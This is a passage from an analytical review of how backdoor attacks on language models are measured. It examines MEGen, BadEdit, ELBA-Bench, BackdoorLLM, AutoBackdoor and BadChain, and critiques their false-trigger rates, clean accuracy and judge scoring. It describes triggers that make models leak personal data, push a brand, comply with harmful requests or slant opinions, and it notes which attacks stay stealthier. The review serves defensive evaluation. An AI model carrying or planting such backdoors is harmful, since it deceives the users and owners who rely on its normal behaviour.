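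Some of Llama-2's clean scores were also identical, to two decimal places, after edits with 10, 15, 20 and 30 samples. These were its zero-shot and few-shot accuracy on SST-2, its zero-shot accuracy on AG News and four scores on CoNLL-2003. Four different edits should produce at least a few different answers. The repetition can't be explained by the edits barely affecting ordinary inputs, because the CoNLL-2003 score for locations rose by 2.02 points from its pre-edit value all four times. Either the edits changed the model in almost the same way or several rows share one set of clean results, so the rows are not four independent pieces of evidence that the attack does no damage.

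### Baichuan2 and InternLM

Qiu and colleagues ran smaller tests on two other models, using only SST-2 and CounterFact and one number of samples for each:

| Model | Dataset | Samples | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B-chat | SST-2 | 5 | 89.9% | 70.8% | 99.8% | 0.45% |
| Baichuan2-7B-chat | CounterFact | 30 | 42.4% | 41.9% | 83.1% | 0% |
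| InternLM-7B | SST-2 | 5 | 89.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% | 0% |
| InternLM-7B | CounterFact | 15 | 37.6% | 37.6% | 93.9% | 0% |

The paper reports that the attack continues to perform well on Baichuan2, including in clean accuracy. But the model's clean accuracy on SST-2 fell by 19 points, almost half the distance between its original score and chance, which means 167 fewer correct answers on 872 reviews. An owner who tried the model on ordinary reviews would probably notice the drop.

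The planted text appeared on only about four of the ordinary reviews, so it doesn't explain the lost accuracy. The edit may have made the model worse at judging sentiment, or changed the form of its answers so that the scoring program no longer recognised some of them. Qiu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on SST-2 restored the edited model's accuracy but didn't remove the backdoor. Accuracy rose to 96.55%, exactly the score of a clean model with the same training, and the ASR was still 96.3%.

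On SST-2, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on Baichuan2 and 90.7% of the time on InternLM. But it did far less damage to InternLM, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden might prefer that model despite the lower success rate.

### Can an ordinary word be a safe trigger?

False triggers were rare on Llama-2. The highest rate on any dataset was:

| Dataset | Highest false trigger rate |
|---|---|
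| SST-2 | 0.5% |
| AG News | 0.3% |
| CounterFact | 0.1% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 1.4% |
| CoNLL-2003 | 0.5% |

The summaries counted as false triggers in the CNN/DailyMail peak may all be accurate. Some of the dataset's articles report terrorist attacks, and an accurate summary of one would contain the words that the program searches for. The percentages fit a test set of 500 articles, so 1.4% would be seven summaries, few enough to read. Running the clean model on the same articles would show how many such summaries appear without a backdoor.

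These rates cover prompts with the standard instruction and no trigger. They don't cover users who write the trigger by chance, which seems the most likely accident with this attack. MEGen chooses triggers that fit the instruction, and for other wordings it picked "overall", "only", "main" and "specific". Anybody might ask a model to classify the overall sentiment of a review. This isn't a false trigger, since the full trigger is present, but it would activate the backdoor without the attacker's help, and the owner could discover it.

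Qiu and colleagues count the trigger's ordinary wording as an advantage. They measure it by the similarity in meaning between the prompt with and without the trigger, which was above 99% on every dataset, and by *perplexity*, which is higher the less probable a text is according to a language model. On SST-2, triggered prompts had a perplexity of 37, compared with 51 to 61 for three attacks that insert rare or scattered words and 26 for one that inserts whole generated sentences. A filter for strange wording would therefore have trouble finding the trigger. But the more natural a trigger is, the more often people will write it by chance, and neither measure reflects this.

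The tests also don't cover near misses. The edit ties the planted phrase to the words "each individual", so a useful test would put those words inside a review, or replace them with "each single", and count how often the planted phrase appears. Yang and colleagues tested parts of their trigger sentence in a similar way.

### Retraining and rewording

Llama-2's backdoor also survived further training. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on clean data with QLoRA, a method that saves memory by training a small set of added weights. Afterwards the ASR was 91.6% to 94.0% on SST-2 and 94.7% to 98.2% on AG News, with no false triggers. The rates were higher on AG News, where the few-shot prompt had greatly weakened the attack. The clean examples presumably never contained the trigger, so they didn't train the model to stop responding to it.

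The clean accuracy on AG News in this test, about 90%, is less certain. Qiu and colleagues report a training set of 7,600 items, which is the size of the dataset's official *test* set. If they used that set for both training and testing, the training data already included many of the answers.

The last experiment varied the wording of the instruction, using 100 versions written by GPT-3.5 for SST-2 and another 100 for AG News. Qiu and colleagues chose a new trigger and planted a new backdoor for each version, and the average ASR was 99.2% on SST-2 and 94.5% on AG News. They take this as evidence that the attack adapts well to different instructions, and it does show that an attacker who knows the instruction in advance can nearly always find a trigger that works with it. But a user who downloads a backdoored model will write an instruction the attacker has never seen. Testing that case would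 require planting one backdoor and trying all 100 versions on it.

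## How is damage to normal behaviour measured?

Most papers look for damage by comparing clean performance on the attacked task before and after the attack. That comparison covers only the first of four ways in which a backdoor can change a model's normal behaviour:

1. The model gets worse at the attacked task, for example by mislabelling ordinary film reviews.
2. It gets worse at tasks the attacker never touched.
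3. The backdoor goes off on inputs that don't contain the full trigger.
4. The style or content of the model's answers drifts in a way that hardly affects its scores.

| Side effect | Where the five datasets can reveal it | Metrics that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower score on the attacked task | The attacked dataset, with its usual metric | ASR, and on CounterFact efficacy |
| Lower scores on unrelated tasks | The other four datasets | Clean performance on the attacked dataset |
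| Activation without the full trigger | All five, if the tester adds parts of the trigger | Clean accuracy and ROUGE |
| Drift in style or content | Mainly CNN/DailyMail, where the model writes several sentences | ROUGE, and accuracy on any task with one-word answers |

A dataset can reveal a loss only if the model did well on it before the attack. Llama-2 did not do well on CoNLL-2003 in the MEGen tests. The third side effect is easiest to score when the target output is almost never a correct answer, such as "Hungarian" on CounterFact or the planted phrases that Target Match counts in summaries. Drift is the hardest to detect. For example, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's patent summaries became much less positive, but their ROUGE scores barely changed.

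Two models can also behave differently despite equal scores. If each labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly but they make their mistakes on different reviews, they disagree on 200 of them. Researchers who edit facts in language models measure *locality*, which is whether the model's answers to unrelated questions stay the same. A backdoor tester could similarly compare the clean and backdoored models' answers one by one.

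### Testing with parts of the trigger

Other backdoors have also fired on fragments of their trigger sentences, as the film-review backdoor described at the start did. Yang and colleagues planted sentence triggers in BERT on five datasets, three of reviews and two of toxic comments. For each trigger they chose five shorter versions that people might write, and averaged the results over them. The clean score is accuracy for the reviews and F1 averaged over the classes for the comments.

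| Dataset | Clean score, unaltered model | Clean score, backdoored model | ASR | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.5 | 93.4 | 96.0% | 63.9% |
| Amazon | 97.0 | 97.0 | 99.5% | 55.2% |
| Yelp | 97.4 | 97.4 | 98.5% | 72.0% |
| Twitter | 93.9 | 93.9 | 100% | 88.0% |
| Jigsaw | 80.8 | 81.0 | 99.5% | 99.2% |

On Jigsaw, the backdoored model scored slightly higher on clean inputs than the unaltered model, but fragments of the trigger activated the backdoor as well as the full trigger did.

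The researchers looked for the cause in BERT's attention scores, which indicate how much weight the model gives each word. In the backdoored model, nearly all the weight fell on the trigger sentence, and much of it still did when they inserted only part of that sentence. This fits the idea that the backdoor activates once enough of the trigger words are present, though attention scores are only a rough guide to what causes an output.

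Yang and colleagues' own attack depends on three separate words, and its training data includes correctly labelled texts that contain only some of them. Its false trigger rates were between 4.1% and 10.3%. On IMDB the rate was 8.4%, but an unaltered model also gave the target label on roughly 6% of texts with inserted fragments. Accidental activation can therefore account for only about two percentage points of the IMDB rate.

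That low rate doesn't count ordinary sentences that happen to contain all three trigger words. For IMDB the words were "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", and the attack succeeded about 96% of the time whatever sentence contained them. A reviewer who mentions going to the cinema with friends at the weekend would therefore set off the backdoor by accident. MEGen's everyday trigger words have the same problem.

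### How often will people write the trigger?

To estimate such accidents, a tester needs to know how common the trigger is in real use. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) compares candidate trigger words across three collections of chats and chooses "dormant". If a word appears in one message in 10,000 and the backdoor always responds to it, an assistant that receives a million messages a day will misfire on about 100 of them. A test on 872 film reviews would probably not include the word.

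*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* reports that four-word and five-word triggers set off the backdoor on 0.1% of general queries, about a tenth of the rate for single-word triggers. But a trigger of $n$ words has $2^n - 2$ incomplete combinations of its words, which is 2 for two words and 30 for five. General queries will contain few of these combinations, so the low rate doesn't show that they fail to set off the backdoor.

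### How close does a false trigger have to be?

In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) measure how quickly the backdoor stops responding as the trigger changes, which a list of fragments doesn't show. They rate each altered trigger's distance from the real one on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that people share online to adapt a language model to a task.

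For a trigger sentence, the distance is the number of character edits to the sentence divided by the number needed to remove it. One trigger is a polite opening that begins "Regarding your inquiry". Those three words alone have a distance of 0.74, and a text with no trigger has a distance of 1. For a trigger topic, the distance depends on similarity in meaning. With Joe Biden as the trigger, Kamala Harris is at 0.28, Barack Obama at 0.35, Elon Musk at 0.88 and Henry Kissinger at 1.

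The tester plots the false trigger rate against distance and takes the area under the curve, called *FTR-AUC*. Suppose the backdoor fires on 95% of inputs at distance 0, 80% at 0.16, 40% at 0.37, 10% at 0.74 and 5% at 1. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.38. If the backdoor fired on 95% of inputs at every distance, the area would be 0.95. A lower figure means the backdoor responds more precisely to its trigger.

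FTR-AUC improves on a single average, but it depends on how the tester builds the scale. The topic scale ends at another American political figure, while the sentence scale ends at no trigger, so the two kinds of FTR-AUC aren't comparable. Counting character edits is also a crude way to measure changes in meaning, because deleting "not" from a sentence takes only a few edits but can reverse what it says.

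The study's ordinary false trigger rates show how much damage to normal behaviour a task score can miss. They come from an existing attack in which the attacker downloads an adapter and trains it further on poisoned samples. Here, the false trigger rate is measured on inputs with an altered trigger or no trigger.

| Adapter's task | Task score, clean | Task score, backdoored | ASR | False trigger rate, clean | False trigger rate, backdoored |
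|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a reply is safe | 0.931 | 0.931 | 82.4% | 4.7% | 14.9% |
| General chat | 0.830 | 0.811 | 86.3% | 0% | 78.2% |
| Masking personal data | 0.957 | 0.957 | 83.6% | 0% | 60.9% |
| Medical questions | 0.649 | 0.640 | 64.3% | 0% | 60.1% |

The adapter for masking personal data had exactly the same task score as before, but it leaked data on 61% of the inputs without the full trigger. The medical adapter was meant to recommend one brand of medicine when a question involved a basketball player, but it recommended that brand almost as often when the question was about something else.

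Chen, Sun and colleagues' own attack lowered these rates, though in general chat it still fired on 34.5% of inputs without the full trigger.

### False triggers in ELBA-Bench

Liu and colleagues compare the false trigger rates of many attacks. The table gives their results for Llama2-7B-Chat on Twitter, where the model labels tweets as hateful or normal (target label "normal"), and Emotion, where it names the feeling in a message (target label "joy"). It also gives the share of ordinary texts that each backdoored model labelled wrongly.

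| Attack | Trigger | Twitter, ordinary errors | Twitter, false trigger rate | Emotion, ordinary errors | Emotion, false trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Rare word | 8.0% | 10.5% | 35.8% | 29.3% |
| GBTL | Word found by optimisation | 6.5% | 8.8% | 32.8% | 13.3% |
| CBA | Two separate words | 7.5% | 99.0% | 28.5% | 33.8% |
| UBA | Short phrase | 10.0% | 11.3% | 34.8% | 84.0% |
| TPLLM | Two sentences | 11.5% | 8.8% | 36.0% | 13.0% |
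| VPI | Phrase in the instruction | 8.5% | 10.5% | 31.8% | 27.3% |

It isn't fully clear which inputs produced these figures, because the benchmark's formula includes an invalid trigger inserted into the instruction but doesn't list the invalid triggers. For CBA, an obvious choice is one of its two trigger words without the other. BadNets uses the single word "cf", which can't sensibly be split, so its invalid trigger might be "cf" in the wrong place or a different word, and these would test different things.

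The tweets in this test must all have been hateful, because otherwise most of the rates would be near the chance floor of 50%. The rates near 10% are therefore close to what ordinary mistakes would produce, so they don't show that five of the six backdoors fire by accident on a tenth of tweets. CBA's 99% is far above any ordinary error rate.

The emotion results are harder to interpret because the models misclassified about a third of ordinary messages. With four classes and evenly spread mistakes, a model would label about 11% of non-joy messages "joy" without any trigger. A model that tends to guess "joy" when unsure could reach 30%. Only UBA's 84% is clearly too high to explain this way. Its trigger is "practice makes perfect", and perhaps part of that encouraging phrase is enough to suggest joy. A clean model's rate on the same inputs would show how much of each figure the backdoor caused,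 but the benchmark does not give one.

Liu and colleagues conclude that phrase and sentence triggers are more prone to false activation than single words, but the evidence is thin. TPLLM's two sentences had the lowest false-activation rate on Emotion and tied for the lowest on Twitter. With Mistral-7B on Emotion, the single word "cf" had a rate of 62.5%, compared with 15.0% for TPLLM and 14.0% for VPI.

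CBA's result is surprising because its inventors designed it to avoid this problem. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put one trigger word in the instruction and the other in the input, and intend the backdoor to fire only when both are in place. They count seven incorrect arrangements of the words, including both in the instruction, both in the input, and the two swapped. On Emotion, with an earlier Llama model, they report a false trigger rate below 2.06% and an ASR of 100%.

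Huang and colleagues trained their model on examples of all seven mistakes, each paired with its normal answer. ELBA-Bench's description of CBA mentions no such examples, and without them little in its training would stop the model from reacting to the first word alone. The benchmark also used only 500 training texts for Emotion, compared with 16,000 in the original experiment. Either difference could explain the gap. The 99% is probably a fair result for the version Liu and colleagues ran but a poor guide to how the original attack performs.

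A low false trigger rate can also mean that the backdoor barely works. With Mistral-7B, CBA had a false trigger rate of 100% on AG News but 9.5% on SST-2, where its raw ASR was 63%, not far above the chance floor of 50%. In image classification, *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) treats attacks with low success rates as a separate group because a failed backdoor leaves few traces.

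### Measuring drift

A backdoor can make the target output more likely without making it the most likely output. Suppose a medical model's chance of naming the attacker's brand at a given point rises from 0% to 20%. A tester who always takes the model's most probable word would record no false triggers, even though a chatbot that picks words at random in proportion to their probability would name the brand one time in five.

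Chen, Sun and colleagues propose *LogitBias* to measure this. Let $X$ be a set of inputs without the exact trigger and $B$ the set of tokens that belong to the target output. Then

$$\text{LogitBias} = \frac{1}{|X|\,|B|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{t \in B}\left[P_{\text{backdoored}}(t \mid x) - P_{\text{clean}}(t \mid x)\right]$$

In the example, with one brand name, LogitBias is 0.2. Calculating it requires the model's probabilities, a clean copy for comparison, and knowledge of the target output. An owner who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its target output therefore can't calculate it. The measure would also miss any drift that doesn't involve the target's words.

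For general chat, the task score in the study is *MAUVE*, which compares a collection of the model's texts with a collection of reference texts. It is suited to measuring changes in style because no single answer has to match a stored one. But the attack with a false trigger rate of 78.2% lowered MAUVE only from 0.830 to 0.811. MAUVE reflects only the sampled answers, and general questions will seldom bring up politicians who resemble the trigger.

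On CNN/DailyMail, a tester could compare the clean and backdoored models' summaries of the same articles on length, sentiment and copying, as well as ROUGE. Thota and Nilizadeh found the shift towards copying this way. These checks find only the changes that testers think to measure, so reading some of the summaries is also useful.

### Can editing a few weights damage everything else?

BadEdit and MEGen plant backdoors by model editing, which is supposed to leave the rest of the model unchanged. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption for ordinary edits to facts. The researchers applied four editing methods to GPT2-XL and two 7-billion-parameter Llama models, then tested the models on eight unrelated tasks using zero-shot prompts. The tasks included chat summarisation (SAMSum), entity recognition (CoNLL-2003),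 sentiment (SST-2) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

Scores fluctuated and tended to fall as the number of edits grew. With methods that can insert many facts at once, larger batches usually did more harm. The worst method, KN, reduced scores on all eight tasks to nearly zero after a single edit, although it changed less than 1% of the weights.

The edited model had probably stopped giving recognisable answers at all, because it scored near zero on SST-2, where guessing between the two labels would get about 50%. Becoming bad at judging sentiment would not by itself explain so low a score. If so, the same failure caused all eight collapses, and any of the tasks would have exposed it. The choice of tasks matters when the damage is milder.

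Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to the size of the weight changes. With the ROME method on GPT2-XL, one edit changed 20% of the affected weights by more than 7.7% of their original value. After 15 edits, 73% had changed by that much. Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the 40% of changes that are largest relative to the original weight and cancels the others. It retained more than 94% of the edits' effectiveness and protected summarisation and question answering fairly well, but sentiment analysis remained difficult to protect. They leave open whether RECT works for larger numbers of edits.

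These experiments changed facts and planted no backdoors, so they show a risk of the technique, not the damage done by any particular attack. BadEdit left its two unrelated question-answering scores almost unchanged, which shows that the harm can be avoided on some tasks. After the SST-2 attack, it did not test summarisation or entity recognition, which are among the abilities that Gu and colleagues saw decline.

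Chen, Sun and colleagues use a related idea for LoRA adapters. Their attack blends a poisoned adapter with the clean one and keeps more of the clean weights where these matter most to the task. Task scores ranged from 1.4 points below to 2.3 points above those of the clean adapters. These scores cover only the adapters' own tasks, so they don't measure performance on unrelated ones.

### Can one exam replace separate tests?

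Running many tasks takes time, so papers often use one broad test instead. For their classification attacks, Huang and colleagues measure damage by accuracy on the attacked dataset. For an attack on a general assistant, they use the multiple-choice exam MMLU, with five solved examples in each prompt. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* uses MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and reports a drop of less than 1%.

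MMLU covers 57 subjects, a program can mark it, and its scores are easy to compare between papers. It would have revealed the collapse that KN caused. It can also reveal damage that SST-2 misses, since an edited model may still classify film reviews correctly but lose knowledge of law or chemistry.

A multiple-choice exam is a weak substitute for the other tests. The model answers with a letter, so the exam can't show whether its summaries have become repetitive or whether it still lists every name in a news story. An average over many subjects can also hide damage to one of them. If an edit reduced accuracy on one subject from 70% to the 25% expected by chance and left the other 56 unchanged, the average would fall by only 0.8 points, assuming all subjects count equally.

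The solved examples can also hide damage. They show the model what an answer looks like, so a model that no longer follows instructions given without examples may still do well. Gu and colleagues' zero-shot prompts are a stricter test of this and are closer to how most people use an assistant.

MMLU is least useful for detecting false triggers. In Huang and colleagues' attack on the assistant, the backdoor makes the model end its response with a sentence containing a malicious link. If the backdoor activated during MMLU, the model could add the link and still score the point by choosing the right letter. Searching the answers for the link would catch this with almost no extra work. Testers would still learn little about partial triggers, which they have to add to the questions deliberately.

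## Do results on these datasets predict what happens in other uses?

An SST-2 result is useful to a chatbot's owner only if attacks that do well on SST-2's film reviews also do well on chatbot requests. In ELBA-Bench, Liu and colleagues tested six fine-tuning attacks on three models, using both labelling and free-text tasks, so readers can check whether the attacks rank in the same order on both kinds of task.

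### Rankings change with the task

Two of the benchmark's tasks have no fixed labels. AdvBench contains harmful requests, and the trigger is meant to make the model comply instead of refusing. The code task tests whether the trigger makes the model write faulty code. The table compares attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent for both tasks with those for Emotion, where the model names the feeling in a message.

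| Attack | Llama2-7B: Emotion | AdvBench | Code | Mistral-7B: Emotion | AdvBench | Code | Llama2-13B: Emotion | AdvBench | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 80.5 | 44.0 | 22.7 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 88.7 | 46.8 | 84.0 | 39.0 |
| GBTL | 97.8 | 27.5 | 45.0 | 99.8 | 33.0 | 86.3 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 82.7 |
| CBA | 99.5 | 69.0 | 65.0 | 100 | 31.0 | 94.3 | 72.3 | 79.5 | 93.3 |
| UBA | 99.0 | 85.5 | 90.7 | 100 | 89.0 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 80.5 | 92.0 |
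| TPLLM | 59.3 | 87.0 | 74.7 | 99.5 | 93.0 | 88.7 | 54.5 | 88.0 | 66.3 |
| VPI | 100 | 14.8 | 96.4 | 100 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 100 | 78.3 | 88.7 |

On Llama2-7B-Chat, VPI had a perfect score on Emotion but the lowest score on AdvBench, while TPLLM came last on Emotion and first on AdvBench. VPI reached about 80% on AdvBench with the other two models, so its low score is probably specific to that model or training run. TPLLM's results were more consistent across models. It had the highest AdvBench score with all three and was weak on Emotion with both Llama models, though not with Mistral.

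A rank correlation puts a number on this. It is 1 if two tasks put the attacks in the same order, −1 if one order is the exact reverse of the other, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the six attacks above, it comes to:

| Pair of tasks | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion and code | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Emotion and AdvBench | −0.54 | −0.64 | −0.66 |
| AdvBench and code | 0.03 | −0.29 | −0.43 |

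Six attacks are too few to estimate these figures precisely, and on Mistral the Emotion scores all lie within two points of each other, so their order there means little. Still, Emotion scores were a moderate guide to scores on the code task and a misleading guide to AdvBench scores with every model. Scores on code and AdvBench, the two free-text tasks, agreed with each other less well than Emotion scores agreed with code scores, so the split between classification and generation doesn't explain the results. Trigger design alone probably doesn't explain them either, because AdvBench is the only one of the three tasks where the model's safety training works against the attacker. VPI's high code scores may also be partly due to the code dataset coming from the paper that proposed VPI.

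Liu and colleagues conclude that longer triggers work better when the model writes text. TPLLM, which uses a two-sentence trigger, led on AdvBench, but BadNets, which uses the single word "cf", came within four points of it on two of the three models. On the code task, TPLLM never ranked higher than third.

The benchmark's refusal rate can't be used as defined. Liu and colleagues define it as the share of *triggered* requests that the model refuses. For TPLLM on Llama2-7B-Chat, the refusal rate is 97.5% and the ASR is 87%, but a model can't refuse 97.5% of a set of requests and comply with 87% of them. The refusal rate presumably covers requests without the trigger, and would then be a useful check for false triggers.

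An attack that fails on classification tasks can also succeed on other tasks. ICLAttack, which puts poisoned examples in the prompt, did no better than chance on SST-2 and AG News with Llama2-7B-Chat. With the same model, it had attack success rates of 67% to 72% on three sets of factual questions. IBA had a perfect score on SST-2 but scored only 53% on one of those sets. Liu and colleagues don't report how often a clean model gives the attacker's answers to these questions, but it would seldom do so by accident.

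### Does a backdoor spread to tasks it was not planted in?

Liu and colleagues describe high scores on several datasets as strong generalisation across datasets. But each dataset has its own target label, so they evidently planted a new backdoor for each one. Their results show that an attacker can reuse the method, but not whether a single backdoor carries over from one task to another.

Two papers from 2023 tested whether backdoors carry over to other tasks or datasets. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues used as few as 100 poisoned samples to make models treat a chosen phrase as negative, or produce useless output when it appeared. The effect also appeared on tasks that were absent from the training data. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues poisoned only the instructions, not the texts or labels. They reported attack success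 rates above 90% on four datasets, and found that the poisoned models behaved the same way on 15 other datasets without further training.

Those models are old, and the newer benchmarks do little to update the finding. ELBA-Bench includes Xu and colleagues' attack as ITBA, but has no AdvBench or code results for it. *BackdoorLLM* is slightly more informative. Its backdoors for refusals and insults use 500 training and 200 test instructions from Alpaca, which mixes requests for jokes, code and edited sentences. A trigger can evidently produce the same output across very different requests, as MEGen's did with its planted phrase, but *BackdoorLLM*'s training data contained the same mix of requests as its test data.

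Anyone repeating the 2023 experiments would have to decide in advance what counts as transfer. If the target on SST-2 is "negative", its equivalent in a summary might be the word itself, a gloomy tone or a false claim. Replacing "Negative" with "Bad" lowered BadEdit's score by about 40 points on the same film reviews, which gives some reason to expect limited transfer from attacks on labels.

### One trigger, four aims

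In *BackdoorLLM*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models with five attacks and gave each attack four different aims. These are the ASRs on triggered inputs for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Attack | Trigger | Wrong sentiment label | Insult | Refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | 53.7% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 26.3% |
| BadNets | One odd word | 100% | 65.0% | 94.5% | 87.9% |
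| VPI | "Discussing OpenAI" | 95.5% | 13.8% | 99.0% | 81.8% |
| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" | 98.8% | 5.1% | 54.9% | 82.8% |
| MTBA | One of the three above | 87.5% | 18.6% | 89.9% | 83.8% |
| CTBA | All three together | 98.9% | 63.3% | 82.2% | 84.9% |

BadNets, Sleeper and CTBA score almost the same on sentiment labels because that test is too easy to show differences between them, but their scores for insults range from 5% to 65%.

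Li and colleagues suggest that a number such as "2024" is not distinctive enough for a large model to associate with the target. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same trigger worked 83% of the time on harmful requests, and 93% of the time for refusals on the 13-billion-parameter model. The printed examples for insults and refusals, the two aims on which Sleeper did worst here, show "Current year 2023" instead of the stated trigger. If some test prompts also had the wrong year, the low scores would partly measure how the model responds to a similar but incorrect trigger.

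The paper reports insults in a column headed "sentiment steering". In the examples, the model writes "You are stupid!" and then often answers the question. This is planted text that a keyword search would find, not the slanted opinion that the heading suggests. Li and colleagues do not explain how they scored sentiment steering, refusals or harmful compliance.

The clean-model baseline for harmful requests is also unreliable. For the two Llama-2 models, with and without the trigger, the rates are 21.05%, 26.32%, 10.53% and 15.79%. These match 4, 5, 2 and 3 out of 19, so each rate may be based on as few as 19 prompts. With that few, one answer changes the rate by about five points.

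With Mistral-7B, the backdoor's measured effect depends on the baseline. The clean model complied with 83.2% of triggered harmful requests and the backdoored models with an average of 88.9%, a difference of less than six points. But the backdoored models complied with only 57.6% of harmful requests without the trigger, so the trigger raised their compliance by 31 points. Their training data paired untriggered harmful requests with safe replies, which probably made them safer than the original model in ordinary use.

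Defences that worked against one aim did not work as well against another either. CleanGen, which compares the suspect model's word probabilities with those of a second model and replaces suspicious words, cut the average ASR for refusals from 84.1% to 0.09%, but the average for harmful compliance was still 42.2%. With CROW, which retrains a model to process text more consistently from layer to layer, the averages were 4.7% for refusals and 85.6% for harmful compliance.

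The average undefended rate for harmful compliance is 84.2% in the paper's main results, and every defence in the comparison except CleanGen changed it by less than 1.5 points. The paper also gives the undefended rate as 96.1%, which makes every defence look at least slightly useful, but that column mistakenly repeats the figures for sentiment labels. Li and colleagues point out that refusals are worded almost identically, whereas harmful answers vary, so a defence against harmful compliance has no single output to suppress.

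### Recommendations, false claims and paper reviews

*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors with aims that a real attacker might have. A language-model agent picked natural-sounding triggers and wrote the poisoned samples. One backdoor made models recommend McDonald's when a question mentioned fast food, and another made them describe McDonald's as an AI company.

To score these, a program searched the answers to about 50 test prompts for the brand name. A GPT model then checked whether the name appeared in a meaningful context in ambiguous outputs, such as garbled text.

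| Model | Recommendation, 10 poisoned samples | Recommendation, 200 | False claim, 10 | False claim, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 96.3% | 25.5% | 98.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.3% | 94.2% | 60.8% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.8% | 94.7% | 13.1% | 63.1% |

Qwen's 63.1% contradicts the abstract's report of success above 90%. The gap between Qwen's two results is informative because both involve the same brand, scoring and number of samples. McDonald's is a natural answer to a question about fast food, whereas calling it an AI company goes against what the model has learned. There was a similar obstacle in the BadEdit task of replacing a person's real mother tongue with "Hungarian".

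However, a natural target raises the baseline. Clean Llama-3.1 named McDonald's in 33.4% of its answers about fast food. With that baseline, the correction formula reduces a measured rate of 60.7% to 41%, and one of 96.3% to 94%. The search also can't distinguish a recommendation of McDonald's from a list that mentions it beside four competitors. With 50 prompts, a rate of 90% has a margin of error of about eight points, so small differences between attacks may be due to chance.

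The third backdoor targeted reviews of scientific papers. Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model first on reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference, and then on data that included poisoned reviews. A sentence calling the study "an important milestone" was meant to trigger a "strong accept". On 100 test papers, the ASR was 8% when a tenth of the second-stage data was poisoned and 56% when half of it was.

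They suspect that the length of a paper weakens the trigger. But the task also differs from the other two in its model, training data and target, so length is only one possible explanation. It also isn't clear how they matched ratings to the target. The printed example of a successful attack ends with a rating of 8 and doesn't contain the words "strong accept".

Fine-tuning on new clean reviews completely removed the review backdoor. On the recommendation task, the attack success rate was still 73.5% after fine-tuning on 200 general instructions. The review backdoor may have been weaker to begin with, but the defence against it also used training data from the attacked task, which would give that defence an advantage.

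### Slanted opinions, and how far to trust a judge

A text search can find a brand name in a model's answer, but judging whether the answer is slanted requires reading it. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-nano as the judge. They tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat more negative or more positive about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI, using five attacks and poisoning between 5% and 100% of the training data. GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the average by 10.

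The clean model scored 0.13. VPI, whose trigger in this study is the topic itself, added the most negativity, averaging 0.37. The average rose to 0.48 when the training answers put a normal response before the slanted one. These figures are average ratings, not the share of answers that were hostile.

Attempts to plant a positive slant barely moved the score, which never fell below 0.10. Das and colleagues conclude that positive backdoors are harder to plant. One piece of their evidence doesn't depend on the judge. On all three topics, the original model gave the positive training answers a lower probability than the negative ones. But the scale would also hide a successful positive backdoor, because its lowest point covers everything from no negativity to open support. A balanced answer and an advertisement could both score 0.

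The judge's instructions don't name the topic either, and the judge is given the answer without the question. A text that attacks opponents of abortion might therefore get a high negativity score even though it favours abortion.

Scores can also mislead when training has damaged the model. The highest score in the study, 0.61, came from a model trained by direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU had fallen from 46% to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Some of its apparent hostility might have been incoherent text, which the judge was not told to exclude. *AutoBackdoor*'s second check was meant to catch this problem.

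A judge's instructions can also favour one attack over another. In *AutoBackdoor*, GPT-4 rated how natural each triggered prompt looked, and the new attack got the top score of 5 while BadNets got 2. The instructions gave "BadMagic", the trigger for BadNets, as an example of a suspicious word. GPT-4 might well have flagged it anyway, but the comparison would be fairer without the hint.

Human checks make it possible to correct for a judge's errors when the verdict is yes or no. Let $h$ be the share of truly slanted answers that the judge flags, $f$ the share of other answers that it flags by mistake, and $q$ the share it flags overall. The true rate is then

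$$p = \frac{q - f}{h - f}$$

If the judge catches 90% of slanted answers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, a reported rate of 20% means a true rate of 12.5%, and a reported rate of 10% means a true rate of zero. To estimate these two rates, $h$ and $f$, people have to label a sample of outputs. The sample should include outputs from the backdoored model, because the judge may make different mistakes on damaged text. Das and colleagues leave human validation to future work.

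### Reasoning steps

BadChain attacks the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The attacker adds solved examples to the prompt without changing the model's weights. In these examples, a trigger leads to an extra step, such as multiplying the result of a sum by 2.1. Testers count how often the extra step appears, and separately how often the final answer is the one the attacker intended.

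The two counts can differ widely. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Li and colleagues found the extra step in 82.5% of Llama-2-7B's answers but the target answer in only 8.6%. For Llama-3-70B, the figures were 99.2% and 84.4%. Their paper and ELBA-Bench both conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable.

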